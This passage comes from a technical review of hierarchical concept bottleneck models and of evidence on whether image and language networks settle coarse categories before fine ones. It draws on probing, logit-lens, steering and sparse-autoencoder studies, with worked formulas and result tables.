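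$$p(j \mid v) = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(z\,C_v^\top)\,W_v}{T_v}\right), \qquad p(k) = b_k \prod_{v \text{ on the path to } k} p(\text{next node} \mid v)$$

The product of z and C gives the concept scores, W holds the weights, and T is a learned temperature. Lower temperatures make the choice more decisive. Suppose the root has only two concepts, "fur texture" with a score of 0.25 and "side doors" with 0.15. If their weights are 1 and −1 for "animal", and the reverse for "vehicle", the two sums are 0.1 and −0.1. Dividing by a temperature of 0.05 gives 2 and −2, so "animal" gets a probability of 0.98.

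The last factor, b, is a learned correction for each class. (As printed, training could lower its loss without limit by raising every b, so the code presumably keeps these factors in check somehow.)

For one CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, the path runs from "animal" to "domesticated" to "cat". The strongest concepts include "fur texture" at the root, "pointed ears" at the next node and "sensory whiskers" at the last. A flat model's explanation of the same picture includes "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

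Wang and Paschke argue that the tree also limits leakage. If CLIP's list has d numbers, a flat model can keep the classes separable with a number of random concepts proportional to d. In a tree with m inner nodes, each node sees only its own concepts, so each needs that many, and the whole tree needs m times as many. This raises the price of leakage without ruling it out. Their results for CIFAR-10, with random phrases and four inner nodes, fit the argument:

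| Random phrases in total | Flat model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5% | 30.1% |
| 64 | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 256 | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| 512 | 92.6% | 90.4% |

With 256 phrases, the tree has 64 per node and does about as well as a flat model with 64 in total. Adding inner nodes leaves fewer phrases for each one. With 60 random phrases, accuracy fell from 88.4 percent with one inner node to 71.9 percent with four and 54.1 percent with nine.

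### How much leakage remains

In the main comparison, the flat model was LaBo, an earlier bottleneck, and the tree chose from the same candidate concepts. The number of effective concepts is the average number used to predict a class:

| Dataset | Effective concepts, flat | Effective concepts, tree | Accuracy, flat | Accuracy, tree | Random phrases, flat | Random phrases, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
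| CIFAR-10 | 58 | 7 | 90.93% | 91.59% | 89.20% | 76.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 184 | 55 | 70.98% | 72.29% | 68.50% | 62.00% |
| 200 bird species | 358 | 109 | 65.13% | 65.68% | 52.23% | 47.08% |
| TinyImageNet | 369 | 92 | 69.86% | 70.79% | 68.78% | 64.89% |
| ImageNet | 868 | 339 | 72.86% | 72.88% | 72.82% | 69.61% |

The tree matches the flat model's accuracy with far fewer concepts, but I'd treat the figure of 7 as approximate. Sixty concepts over four nodes make 15 per node, so a path through two nodes should involve about 30, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts concepts for a tree. A separate experiment is easier to interpret because it penalised concept weights until both kinds of model used the same number of effective concepts per class. With five per class on CIFAR-10, the tree reached 90.7 percent accuracy and a flat model 85.9 percent.

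The tree reduces leakage, but much of it remains. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, the tree reaches 76 percent with random, meaningless phrases. On TinyImageNet, where guessing would give 0.5 percent, random phrases reach 64.89 percent and meaningful ones add only 5.9 points. Since the tree can reach most of its accuracy without meaningful concepts, its accuracy can't confirm that the concept "pointed ears" responds to pointed ears. These results don't prove, however, that the model with meaningful concepts ignores their meaning.

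Meaning explains only part of the accuracy gap between meaningful concepts and random phrases. Wang and Paschke selected the meaningful concepts for how well they separated the classes, but apparently drew the random phrases without selection. When they picked meaningful concepts at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.3 percent, only about five points above random phrases. Selecting the most useful concepts added another 11 points. On the bird dataset, meaning accounted for slightly more than half of the gap. A fairer control would select the most useful phrases from a large random pool.

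The published paths also contain concept names that don't match the image. The model correctly classified a weightlifter's "clean and jerk" with a path probability of 98.8 percent, but the top concepts at the root included "standing musician posture" and "child-sized cleaning tool". Only the last step used sensible evidence, such as weight plates on a barbell. Wang and Paschke suggest that the quality of the last concepts may matter most for the answer. That would weaken a coarse-to-fine explanation, because its first steps would then be right for reasons that their concept names don't describe.

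### Whether a prediction uses only the concepts on its path

Wang and Paschke say that the tree isolates a prediction from concepts off its path. This is true of a single class's score, apart from the correction b. The score for "cat" is a product of probabilities from the root, animal and domesticated nodes, so a concept that belongs only to the vehicle node can't affect it.

The prediction is the class with the highest score, so it also depends on nodes off the path to that class, as in a soft neural-backed decision tree. A higher score for "side doors" at the vehicle node could raise the score for "car" above the score for "cat", even if nothing on the path to "cat" changed.

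Setting the corrections aside, this can't happen to a class whose path probability is above 0.5. All four examples in the paper are above that level. In one of them, the model confused a parking meter with a reel. That prediction had a path probability of 0.687, and the second step was split 69 to 31, so a reader could tell that it was unreliable. Reporting the share of predictions below 0.5 would show how often the path leaves out something decisive.

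The path also excludes fewer concepts than it seems to, since even a cat's path can include vehicle concepts. The root pools concepts from every class, so it can use the absence of "side doors" to help recognise a cat. That absence is reasonable evidence for "animal rather than vehicle", so vehicle concepts are relevant at the root, and the tree excludes them only after that step.

### Trees with random groups

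If a tree's groups were important to classification, replacing them with random ones should do damage. Wang and Paschke compared their tree with one clustered from classifier weights, as in a neural-backed decision tree, and with one that grouped classes at random:

| Dataset | Random tree | Tree from classifier weights | Tree from CLIP's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.82% | 91.00% | 92.26% |
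| CIFAR-100 | 69.97% | 71.13% | 72.16% |
| Actions in video frames | 81.53% | 82.28% | 85.44% |
| 200 bird species | 60.44% | 66.24% | 65.79% |
| TinyImageNet | 60.35% | 70.84% | 71.24% |

The random tree loses only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. Such a tree might group cats with trucks at the first split, and the method would still choose concepts and train weights to make that split work. With few classes, CLIP's numbers evidently contain enough information to separate almost any groups. On TinyImageNet, the random tree loses about 11 points, so sensible groups help when there are many classes and few concepts for each.

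On a small dataset, random groups would have worked almost as well as sensible ones, but a person who reads "animal, then domesticated, then cat" is likely to conclude from the sensible order that the model needed those groups.

The tree itself reduces accuracy very little. Without the concepts, a tree that branches directly on CLIP's output reached 94.67 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.75 percent for an ordinary linear classifier. Most of the accuracy loss comes from passing the information through a small number of concepts.

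### Levels computed side by side

HIL-CBM, presented by Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, uses two bottlenecks instead of a tree. Both receive the same backbone features. One scores general concepts and predicts a broad label such as "dog", and the other scores specific concepts and predicts a narrow one such as "Tibetan mastiff". Neither classifier receives the other's result.

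Training connects the two levels with two penalties, one for heat maps that highlight different parts of the picture and one for labels that don't form a valid path, such as "cat" and "golden retriever". On ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes GPT-4 had sorted into 61 groups, HIL-CBM predicted the narrow label correctly for 75.5 percent of pictures. An earlier flat bottleneck scored 72.0 percent, and only 72.1 percent when given as many concepts as HIL-CBM, so the gain doesn't come simply from having more concepts.

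The two labels often disagree. On ImageNet, the narrow label belonged to the predicted group for 80.8 percent of pictures without the penalty on labels and 84.4 percent with it, so even with the penalty, about one picture in six got a narrow label outside its predicted group. The separate coarse classifier chose the right group for 81.5 percent of pictures, while simply looking up the group of the narrow label gave the right one for 87.8 percent. A developer who wanted only the best coarse label could use the lookup and ignore the general concepts.

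*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) arranges concepts, rather than labels, from general to specific. It uses a version of CLIP that places pictures and phrases in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of nodes in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so trees fit into this space with little distortion. General concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out.

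Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and a picture inside the cone counts as an example of the concept. The cone's half-width ω depends on the concept's distance from the centre, measured here by its norm ‖c‖. With the paper's settings, it is:

$$\omega = \arcsin\left(\frac{0.253}{\lVert c\rVert}\right)$$

A general concept with a norm of 0.27 has a half-width of about 70 degrees, and a more specific one with a norm of 0.5 has about 30. If φ is the angle between the picture and the cone's axis, the concept's score is:

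$$a = \max\left(0,\; \eta - \frac{\phi}{\omega}\right)$$

The number η sets how strict the test is. If η is 1.3, φ is 24 degrees and ω is 30 degrees, the score is 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. A concept with a score of zero is inactive and does not contribute to the classification.

Arranging concepts from general to specific helps most when the classifier may use only a few of them. On ImageNet, with a limit of 10 concepts, the hierarchical model reached 34.6 percent accuracy, compared with 15.5 percent for a flat bottleneck on the same backbone. Their best accuracies were 58.1 and 57.9 percent, respectively.

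### Measuring whether concepts agree

If "school" is active for a picture, "building" should be active too. Uyterlinde and colleagues measure this as:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{cases where the child concept is active and its parent is not}}{\text{cases where the child concept is active}}$$

If "school" is active in 100 pictures and "building" is inactive in 16 of them, the consistency of this pair is 0.84. They took the pairs from WordNet and tested them on ImageNet and on SUN397, a collection of scenes. For comparison, they adjusted a flat model to have equally many active concepts:

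| η | SUN397, flat | SUN397, hyperbolic | ImageNet, flat | ImageNet, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The hyperbolic model does better in every row. With the same backbone, changing only how concepts are scored raised consistency on SUN397 from 0.44 to 0.84 at the loosest setting. But the measurements contradict the paper's description of its scores as "hierarchically consistent by construction". At the strictest setting on SUN397, the parent was missing in 83 percent of cases where a specific concept was active.

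Consistency would be guaranteed if every specific concept's cone lay completely inside its parent's. Training encourages this arrangement but doesn't enforce it, and the paper's values of η stretch or shrink all the cones after training.

A model that activates every concept for every picture scores a perfect 1 on this measure, so Uyterlinde and colleagues matched the number of active concepts.

### Finding concepts inside concepts

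The remaining two designs connect the levels more directly. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* starts from a network that represents each concept with a probability and a list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding for "contains vegetables" may also hold information about which vegetables are present. To find out, the method trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. This small network rebuilds each embedding from a few active units, and each unit becomes a candidate sub-concept, such as "contains onions". The method then trains a new network, HiCEM, with both levels of concepts.

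HiCEM calculates the parent's probability from the sub-concepts. If p⁺ is the probability of the likeliest sub-concept that implies the parent, and p⁻ that of the likeliest one that rules it out, the parent gets:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p^+ + 1 - p^-)$$

If "contains onions" has a probability of 0.9 and the most likely contrary sub-concept has a probability of 0.2, "contains vegetables" gets 0.85. The coarse concept's probability is therefore calculated last.

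The method depends on embeddings that contain more information than their concepts' names convey. On a task about adding handwritten digits, the starting network was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for a bottleneck with plain concept scores. The additional information would count as leakage under a strict definition. The method turns some of it into named sub-concepts, but the final classifier still receives whole embeddings, so unnamed information can still reach it.

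In a study, 20 participants accepted 68 percent of the names given to discovered sub-concepts as examples of the parent concept or as equivalent to it, but only 4 percent of random words. They agreed that a picture showed the named sub-concept in 55 percent of cases, so the names often don't fit individual pictures.

### Searching down a concept tree

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, start from the coarse end. They treat each concept as the difference between a group and its parent. Subtracting CLIP's average for "bear" from its average for "polar bear", for example, might leave something like "white fur". Adding up the differences along a path gives the class at its end:

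$$\text{cat} = \text{animal} + (\text{mammal} - \text{animal}) + (\text{cat} - \text{mammal})$$

For a new picture, their method, HCEP, looks for the path whose differences best rebuild CLIP's numbers:

1. Start at the root, with the whole list of numbers still unexplained.
2. Compare the unexplained part with the concepts one level down, and choose those that point most nearly in the same direction.
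3. Recalculate how much of each concept on the path to use, and subtract the total from the picture's numbers.
4. Continue from the chosen nodes, keeping several of the best paths so that an early mistake isn't final.
5. Give the amounts along the best path to a linear classifier, which predicts the class.

Suppose CLIP represented each concept and picture as only two numbers, with "animal" at (2, 0), "cat" at (2, 1) and "dog" at (2, −1). A picture at (2.1, 0.8) first matches "animal". Subtracting 1.05 times "animal" leaves (0, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the difference between "cat" and "animal". This works because that difference is at right angles to "animal", so refining the answer doesn't change the coarse match. Nguyen and colleagues found that such differences are nearly at right angles to the general concept in CLIP's averages for ImageNet classes.

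Standard matching pursuit considers all concepts at every step, so it can select both "animal" and "vehicle" for the same picture. HCEP's selections matched the correct path better on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, with similar accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the subset. When there were few ImageNet training pictures per class, HCEP was the most accurate of the interpretable methods tested.

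Comparing the explanation's path with the true class's path in the hierarchy measures whether the explanation is correct about the picture, but not whether the classifier relied on that explanation. The final classifier can also combine the amounts in other ways and predict a different class from the one at the end of the explanation's path. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a poor hierarchy can produce incorrect paths.

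### Why agreement between levels is not faithfulness

If a program displays a parent concept whenever its child is active, the two will always agree, whether or not the model used the parent. A coarse label looked up from a fine one agrees with it for the same reason.

Training penalties are less obvious but have the same limitation. Two classifiers that share a backbone can learn to agree because both receive a penalty when they don't, while each continues to work out its own label. Whether a path is faithful to the routing depends on what happens to the fine result when the coarse one changes:

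| Design | What makes the levels agree | Does the coarse result affect the fine one? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Flow Model | The class score is a product along the path | Yes, it raises or lowers every class below it |
| HIL-CBM | A penalty during training | No, unless a person steps in |
| HiCEM | The parent's probability comes from its sub-concepts | No, the fine concepts determine the coarse one |
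| HCEP | The search visits only the children of nodes it has chosen | Yes, but it also compares several complete paths |
| Hyperbolic model | Specific cones lie mostly inside general ones | No, it scores each concept separately |

In the Concept Flow Model and HCEP, the concepts come after CLIP has finished computing its features, so even there the path doesn't show the order in which CLIP's own layers worked. A level can also affect the answer and still have the wrong name. In the earlier example, lowering the score for "teapot" by 1 would lower the logit for dog by 0.75.

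### Correcting a coarse or a fine concept

Concept bottlenecks let a person replace a wrong concept score and rerun the last steps, and a hierarchy should let one coarse correction replace many fine ones. Xie and colleagues show this for a picture on which HIL-CBM got both the broad and the narrow label wrong. Correcting the broad label and blocking all narrow labels outside it produced the right answer. The block adds a connection between broad and narrow labels that the model doesn't normally have. They offer only examples because they consider such debugging difficult to measure fairly.

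Uyterlinde and colleagues simulated corrections on misclassified pictures. Suppressing a concept in their model also suppresses every concept inside its cone. Suppressing concepts that contributed to the error but were absent from the picture corrected the classification of 19 percent more pictures than in a flat model. Some advantage was likely, since one correction can change many scores at once. Suppressing random concepts had almost no effect in either model, so the choice of concept mattered.

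*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* tests corrections at both levels. Correcting the original, coarse concepts helped HiCEM about as much as it helped a network without a hierarchy. Correcting discovered sub-concepts often raised accuracy, but correcting some of them had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy. On images of birds and computer-generated kitchens, sub-concept corrections helped HiCEM more than they helped a network with the same concepts but no hierarchy.

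HiCEM's rule for corrections may explain some of the failures. When a person marks a sub-concept as present, the model sets its probability to 1 and sets the parent's other positive sub-concepts to 0. This works when the sub-concepts are mutually exclusive, such as which digit a picture shows. But a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots, and confirming the onions would set the probability of carrots to 0.

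## Whether ordinary networks settle coarse categories before fine ones

People built the levels into all the concept models in the previous section. A coarse-to-fine explanation would be more natural if networks trained without a hierarchy already worked that way, and many experiments seem to show that they do. This can mean either that a network learns to tell animals from vehicles earlier in training than it learns to tell cats from dogs, or that a trained network works out "animal" in an earlier layer than "cat" each time it classifies a picture. The evidence for the first is much better, but only the second would make a path from "animal" to "cat" a description of how the network reached its answer.

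### Coarse groups come first in training

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, counted how often published image networks mistook one ImageNet class for another. When they sorted the classes by similarity, more than 98 percent of the mistakes fell inside two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts. When they trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, the large blocks were visible after one epoch (one pass through the training pictures), and smaller groups emerged inside them during the second.

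Coarse answers are easier to get right by luck, so high coarse accuracy early in training proves little without a control. Malashin and colleagues controlled for this by sorting ImageNet's 1,000 classes into three real groups (522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others) and also into three random groups of the same sizes. They trained the networks only on the 1,000 classes, then looked up which group each predicted class belonged to. ResNet-50 needed 6 epochs to reach 95 percent of its best accuracy on the real groups and 64 on the random ones. Three other image networks also learned the real groups sooner, as did a language model that sorted texts by topic.

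Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain why this happens in a simplified network. It has two layers of weights and no ReLUs, and it learns to output the properties of whatever item it receives. This table is adapted from their example:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
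| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theory breaks the table into distinctions, each with a strength s (its singular value) that measures how much of the table it accounts for. Animal versus plant has a strength of 1.73, because it involves all four items. Bird versus fish involves only two and has a strength of 1, as does tree versus flower. The time needed to learn a distinction is roughly:

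$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

Here τ sets the pace of learning and ε is the tiny initial strength of each distinction. If ε is 0.01, the network learns animal versus plant after 3.0τ and bird versus fish after 4.6τ. A network with one layer of weights learns every distinction at the same relative pace, so the order depends on depth as well as on the data. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that models trained to predict the next word also learn broad categories faster than narrow ones.

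The simplified network also shows that the order in which a network learns distinctions need not be the order in which it computes them. It has only one hidden layer, which carries all the distinctions together after training. When the network receives "canary", it computes "animal" and "bird" in the same step, although it learned one well before the other.

### Reading labels from successive layers

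Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a layer contains. They record the layer's outputs for many inputs and train a linear classifier to predict a label from those outputs. The more accurate the classifier is, the more easily the label can be read from that layer.

The results for image networks conflict. Alsallakh and colleagues found that early layers could separate broad groups almost as well as the output layer, while narrow groups needed deeper layers. Malashin and colleagues probed ResNet-50 and found that later layers were better for both kinds of label, and that no intermediate layer came close to the last one even on the three coarse groups. They had expected a pattern similar to Alsallakh's, since early layers are known to settle sooner in training. The two teams used different networks and different groups, so both may be right about what they measured. But the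 ResNet-50 result makes it hard to claim that image networks in general finish the coarse decision early.

Developers can push a network towards settling coarse categories first. Alsallakh and colleagues attached extra branches to AlexNet's layers during training, so that the first layer sorted pictures into three broad groups and later layers sorted them into more. They removed the branches after training. This method reduced the share of wrong answers from 42.6 to 34.3 percent. The improvement suggests that ordinary training leaves early layers worse at separating coarse groups than they could be, although some of the gain may come from giving those layers a more direct training signal.

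Probes are also biased towards "coarse first". Suppose a layer has one number for each class, equal to 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. A probe for "animal" can add the numbers for cat and dog and be right every time, even though the layer has no separate state for "animal". The coarse label is therefore readable wherever the fine one is, and often where the fine one isn't. If a probe gets the class right for 40 percent of ImageNet pictures and its errors are spread evenly over the classes, looking up which of the three coarse groups each predicted class belongs to gives the right group about 66 percent of the time. Across layers, coarse accuracy will thus tend to cross any fixed threshold before fine accuracy does. Testing random groups at each layer, as Malashin and colleagues did for each epoch, would correct for the part of the coarse labels' advantage that is due to luck.

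*Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that higher accuracy for coarse categories than for fine ones does not necessarily mean the coarse categories are settled first. Diffusion language models fill in the missing words of a text over many steps. Probes read a word's broad semantic category with 59.8 percent accuracy at the start and 62.3 percent at the end, and the exact word with 13.4 and 15.5 percent. The category was easier to read throughout, but neither accuracy rose much, so there was no stage at which the category became clear and the word did not.

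Every layer of a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, can use the whole picture. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) points out that these networks could therefore, in principle, detect complex things from the first layer. But *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) annotated about 6,600 features in three such networks and found that they still build up gradually, with colours and lines in early layers and objects in later ones. This is the hierarchy of parts and wholes described at the start of the report, not a hierarchy of classes.

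### From "languages" to "Japanese"

Language models offer another way to read a layer. Their last step multiplies the internal state by a matrix to get a logit for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix W to the state h at an earlier layer ℓ, as if the model had to answer at that point:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W h_\ell$$

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, used it to study how irrelevant text misleads models. One prompt stated that Honda makes the Honda Civic and then asked for the original language of a work called *A Secret*. Llama-3 answered "Japanese", but it answered "French" when the sentence about Honda was removed. Across 39 kinds of factual question, the word for the general class, such as "languages", had high logits in the earlier layers, and the logits of specific answers rose from about the middle layers onwards. They conclude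 that the model first forms the class and then refines it.

Their published layer-by-layer example is less tidy than that summary. The lens can read each layer at two points, after its attention step (which brings in information from other words) and after the step that follows. In each layer from 20 to 23, the top word was "languages" at the first point and "English" at the second, so the model alternated between the class and a specific answer. "Japanese" reached the top only at the very end.

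Annotators checked 500 answers that the irrelevant text had influenced, and 84.4 percent belonged to the right class even when they were wrong. This result is equally consistent with a model that settles on "a language" before picking the wrong one and a model with no such stage, because image networks that score all classes in parallel also make most of their mistakes within a group.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the lens assumes the middle layers use the same format as the last one, and that its results are correlational. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top word. "Languages" might rank highly only because the prompt contains the word "language".

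Cheng and colleagues blocked attention to the irrelevant text in two layers, which changed 465 of 1,000 misled answers to ones based on the question. This shows that the irrelevant text caused the errors, but it doesn't test the class step. Testing that would require removing "languages" from the middle layers and checking whether the model still answered with a language.

### A label can be readable without being used

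Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested reading and use side by side. They worked with hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics:

1. Give the model a phrase such as "Tokyo is part of", and record its state for "Tokyo" in an earlier layer and for "Japan" in a later one.
2. From many such pairs, estimate a linear map that takes the first state to the second.
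3. Run the map backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan".
4. To test reading, take a new name and pick the parent whose direction best matches its state.
5. To test use, take a phrase such as "Paris is part of", subtract the direction for France, add the one for Germany, and check whether Germany becomes more probable than France.

The scores are shares of successful cases:

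| Model | Places: read | Places: steer | Organisms: read | Organisms: steer | Topics: read | Topics: steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For organisms, the probe reads the parent from Qwen3 14B about as well as from Qwen3 8B, but steering works only a third as often, a difference the reading scores alone would not have shown. A low steering score doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the parent, since the method may have found a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses. High scores are more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded in 56 percent of cases on average, compared with 0.14 percent for random directions of the same size. Success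 only required the new parent to beat the old one, and the new parent became the top choice among all the options in 31 percent of cases.

These interventions show that parent concepts can affect answers, but they don't show when the model works out those concepts, because Sakata and colleagues changed the state at every layer at once. They also edited the direct parent alone and checked the levels above it. Changing a city's country from Japan to Egypt, for example, should change its continent, while changing it from Japan to China should not. The models only partly behaved this way, and the results varied widely between models and subjects. In this test, editing the more specific concept changed the more general answer, which is the reverse of coarse to fine, but this may only mean that the direction for Egypt also contains information about Africa.

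Probes don't locate the hierarchy in a single place either. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained probes to recognise that a dog is a kind of animal and then reversed the word order. Accuracy for the two orders often peaked at different layers.

### Right angles between parents and children

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) look for hierarchy in the geometry of a model's states, representing each concept by a direction. Moving a state from "bird" towards "fish" should change the kind of animal without making "animal" more or less likely. A child concept's direction should therefore equal its parent's direction plus a refinement at right angles to it. They found this pattern in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet.

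*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and its longer successor, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same right angles appear "practically everywhere", including among concepts with no hierarchy. This can happen when a parent is computed from its children. If three unrelated words have the vectors (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), their average is (1, 1, 1). Treating that average as the parent and subtracting it from the first word gives (2, −1, −1), which is at a right angle to the parent because their dot product is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. "Bolt", "soup" and "flute" would therefore pass the test as children of an invented concept. Park and colleagues estimate a parent with a more elaborate method than averaging, but they also use the words below it. The same arithmetic may explain much of the near-orthogonality that Nguyen and colleagues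 found among CLIP's class averages.

A common control is to pair children with the wrong parents, which makes the right angles disappear, but it would do the same for the invented concept. If we pair "bolt" with the average of three other unrelated words, the cosine is −0.5 instead of 0. The control shows that a parent vector is related to its own children, which is true of any average.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* offers a different explanation, based on how often words appear near each other. Words that are close in WordNet, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often than distant ones. The paper fits a curve in which this tendency shrinks exponentially with distance, then calculates the word vectors that the curve alone would produce. In these vectors, parents and refinements are nearly at right angles. Among the directions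 that separate branches, the one with the most variation splits animals from plants, and those with less variation split birds from fish and trees from flowers. Gemma 2B's word vectors have much the same structure.

The coarse-to-fine order in this result is by size, and all the directions exist at once in a fixed table of word vectors. The paper concludes that the geometry "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". The geometry could still be useful to the model, but its presence is not evidence that the model moves from parent categories to child categories.

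### Sparse autoencoders and the missing animal

Since single units often respond to several unrelated things, it is hard to look for an "animal" unit directly. Sparse autoencoders, which also found the sub-concepts for HiCEM, try to translate a layer's state into cleaner units. For a state x, the autoencoder computes an activation a for each of its own units, with negative values set to zero. Each unit also has a direction d of length one, and the autoencoder rebuilds the state by adding up the directions in proportion to their activations. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a charge for activity:

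$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert x - \sum_j a_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

The penalty keeps most units at zero for any one input, so a person can name a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it.

The developer chooses how many units an autoencoder has, and this number affects how fine-grained the units are. A small autoencoder may have one unit for dogs, while a larger one may have a unit for each of several breeds. Researchers call this feature splitting. Both autoencoders describe the same network, so neither set of units establishes the network's natural level of detail.

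Feature absorption is a more serious problem for anyone looking for a hierarchy. It occurs when a general unit fails to activate on inputs that a specific unit covers. Suppose a layer's state has two numbers. The first is 1 for every animal, and the second is 1 only for cats, so a dog gives (1, 0) and a cat gives (1, 1). Two different autoencoders can rebuild both states perfectly:

| | "Animal" direction | "Cat" direction | Activations for a dog | Activations for a cat | Charge for the cat |
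|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| Absorption | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The second version incurs a lower penalty, so training favours it. Its "cat" unit has absorbed the animal part of the cat's state, and its "animal" unit responds to dogs but not to cats. Someone relying on these units would report that the network recognised the cat but not that it was an animal, even though the first number in the network's own state is 1 for both cats and dogs.

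Nested autoencoders, also called Matryoshka autoencoders after the Russian dolls, are a response to this. They are trained so that a small first set of units rebuilds the state as well as it can alone, then a larger set that includes the first does the same, and so on. If the first set in the example contains only the "animal" unit, the version with separate units rebuilds the cat as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. The version with absorption rebuilds it as (0, 0), with an error of 2. With the penalties added, the totals are 1 + 2λ for separate units and 2 + 1.41λ for absorption, so separate units now have the lower total whenever λ is below about 1.7. The fix isn't perfect, since an "animal" direction tilted slightly towards cats would have a lower total still.

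The nested autoencoder recovers a general feature that the ordinary one obscured. But the training loss puts its general units first, in sets whose sizes the developer chose, so an autoencoder of this kind will produce a coarse-to-fine order whether or not the network computes in that order.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on naming the biological class, order and family of 26 animals. The units that mattered for an animal's class were generally among those that mattered for its order, which were among those that mattered for its family. More specific answers seemed to use the general units and add others. However, the model made mistakes on this task, and attempts to steer its answers with these units worked poorly.

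*The Grounding Gap* (2026) counted units at each layer of Gemma-3-4B. The number that responded to at least one of the test nouns rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. The number that responded to several nouns from one category rose slightly after layer 15 and then stayed level until the last layer. The paper hypothesizes that the shared units handle category-level decisions and the others more specific ones, which would be close to a coarse-to-fine order. However, feature splitting alone can change such counts.

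### Levels that come from the tool

Some methods produce a tree from any data they are given. In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) described each hidden unit of a digit classifier by its correlations with the input pixels and the outputs, then merged similar units step by step to form a hierarchy with every possible number of clusters. Watanabe acknowledges that nothing determines which clustering criterion represents the network best. One split in the published tree adds almost nothing to the explanation, because one of the two resulting clusters behaves almost exactly like the original and the other correlates only weakly with any digit.

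*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) trained two language models on a taxonomy and then clustered their internal states for its items. Clustering recovered the whole tree from the trained models but not from the same models before that training, so the structure can't have come from the clustering method or from the way the models split up words. The models had learned the taxonomy, but a tree recovered from one layer doesn't show whether they go through it level by level.

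The tool's role is especially clear in explanations of single neurons. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), a person supplies the concepts, and a second model marks where each one appears in a set of pictures. A search then looks for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", that best matches where the neuron is active. Each combination's score is the area where it overlaps with the neuron's activity, divided by the total area the two cover.

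For neuron 19 of a network that classifies birds, La Rosa and Gilpin ran the search with three lists of concepts. One list contained whole-bird concepts, such as species and colours, another contained parts of birds, and the third combined all the levels. Each search returned a different explanation. The combined list scored best, as expected, because it includes every option in the shorter lists. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the neuron responds to certain species and colours as well as certain parts. The neuron's activity was the same in all three searches, so the list determined the level of detail in each explanation.

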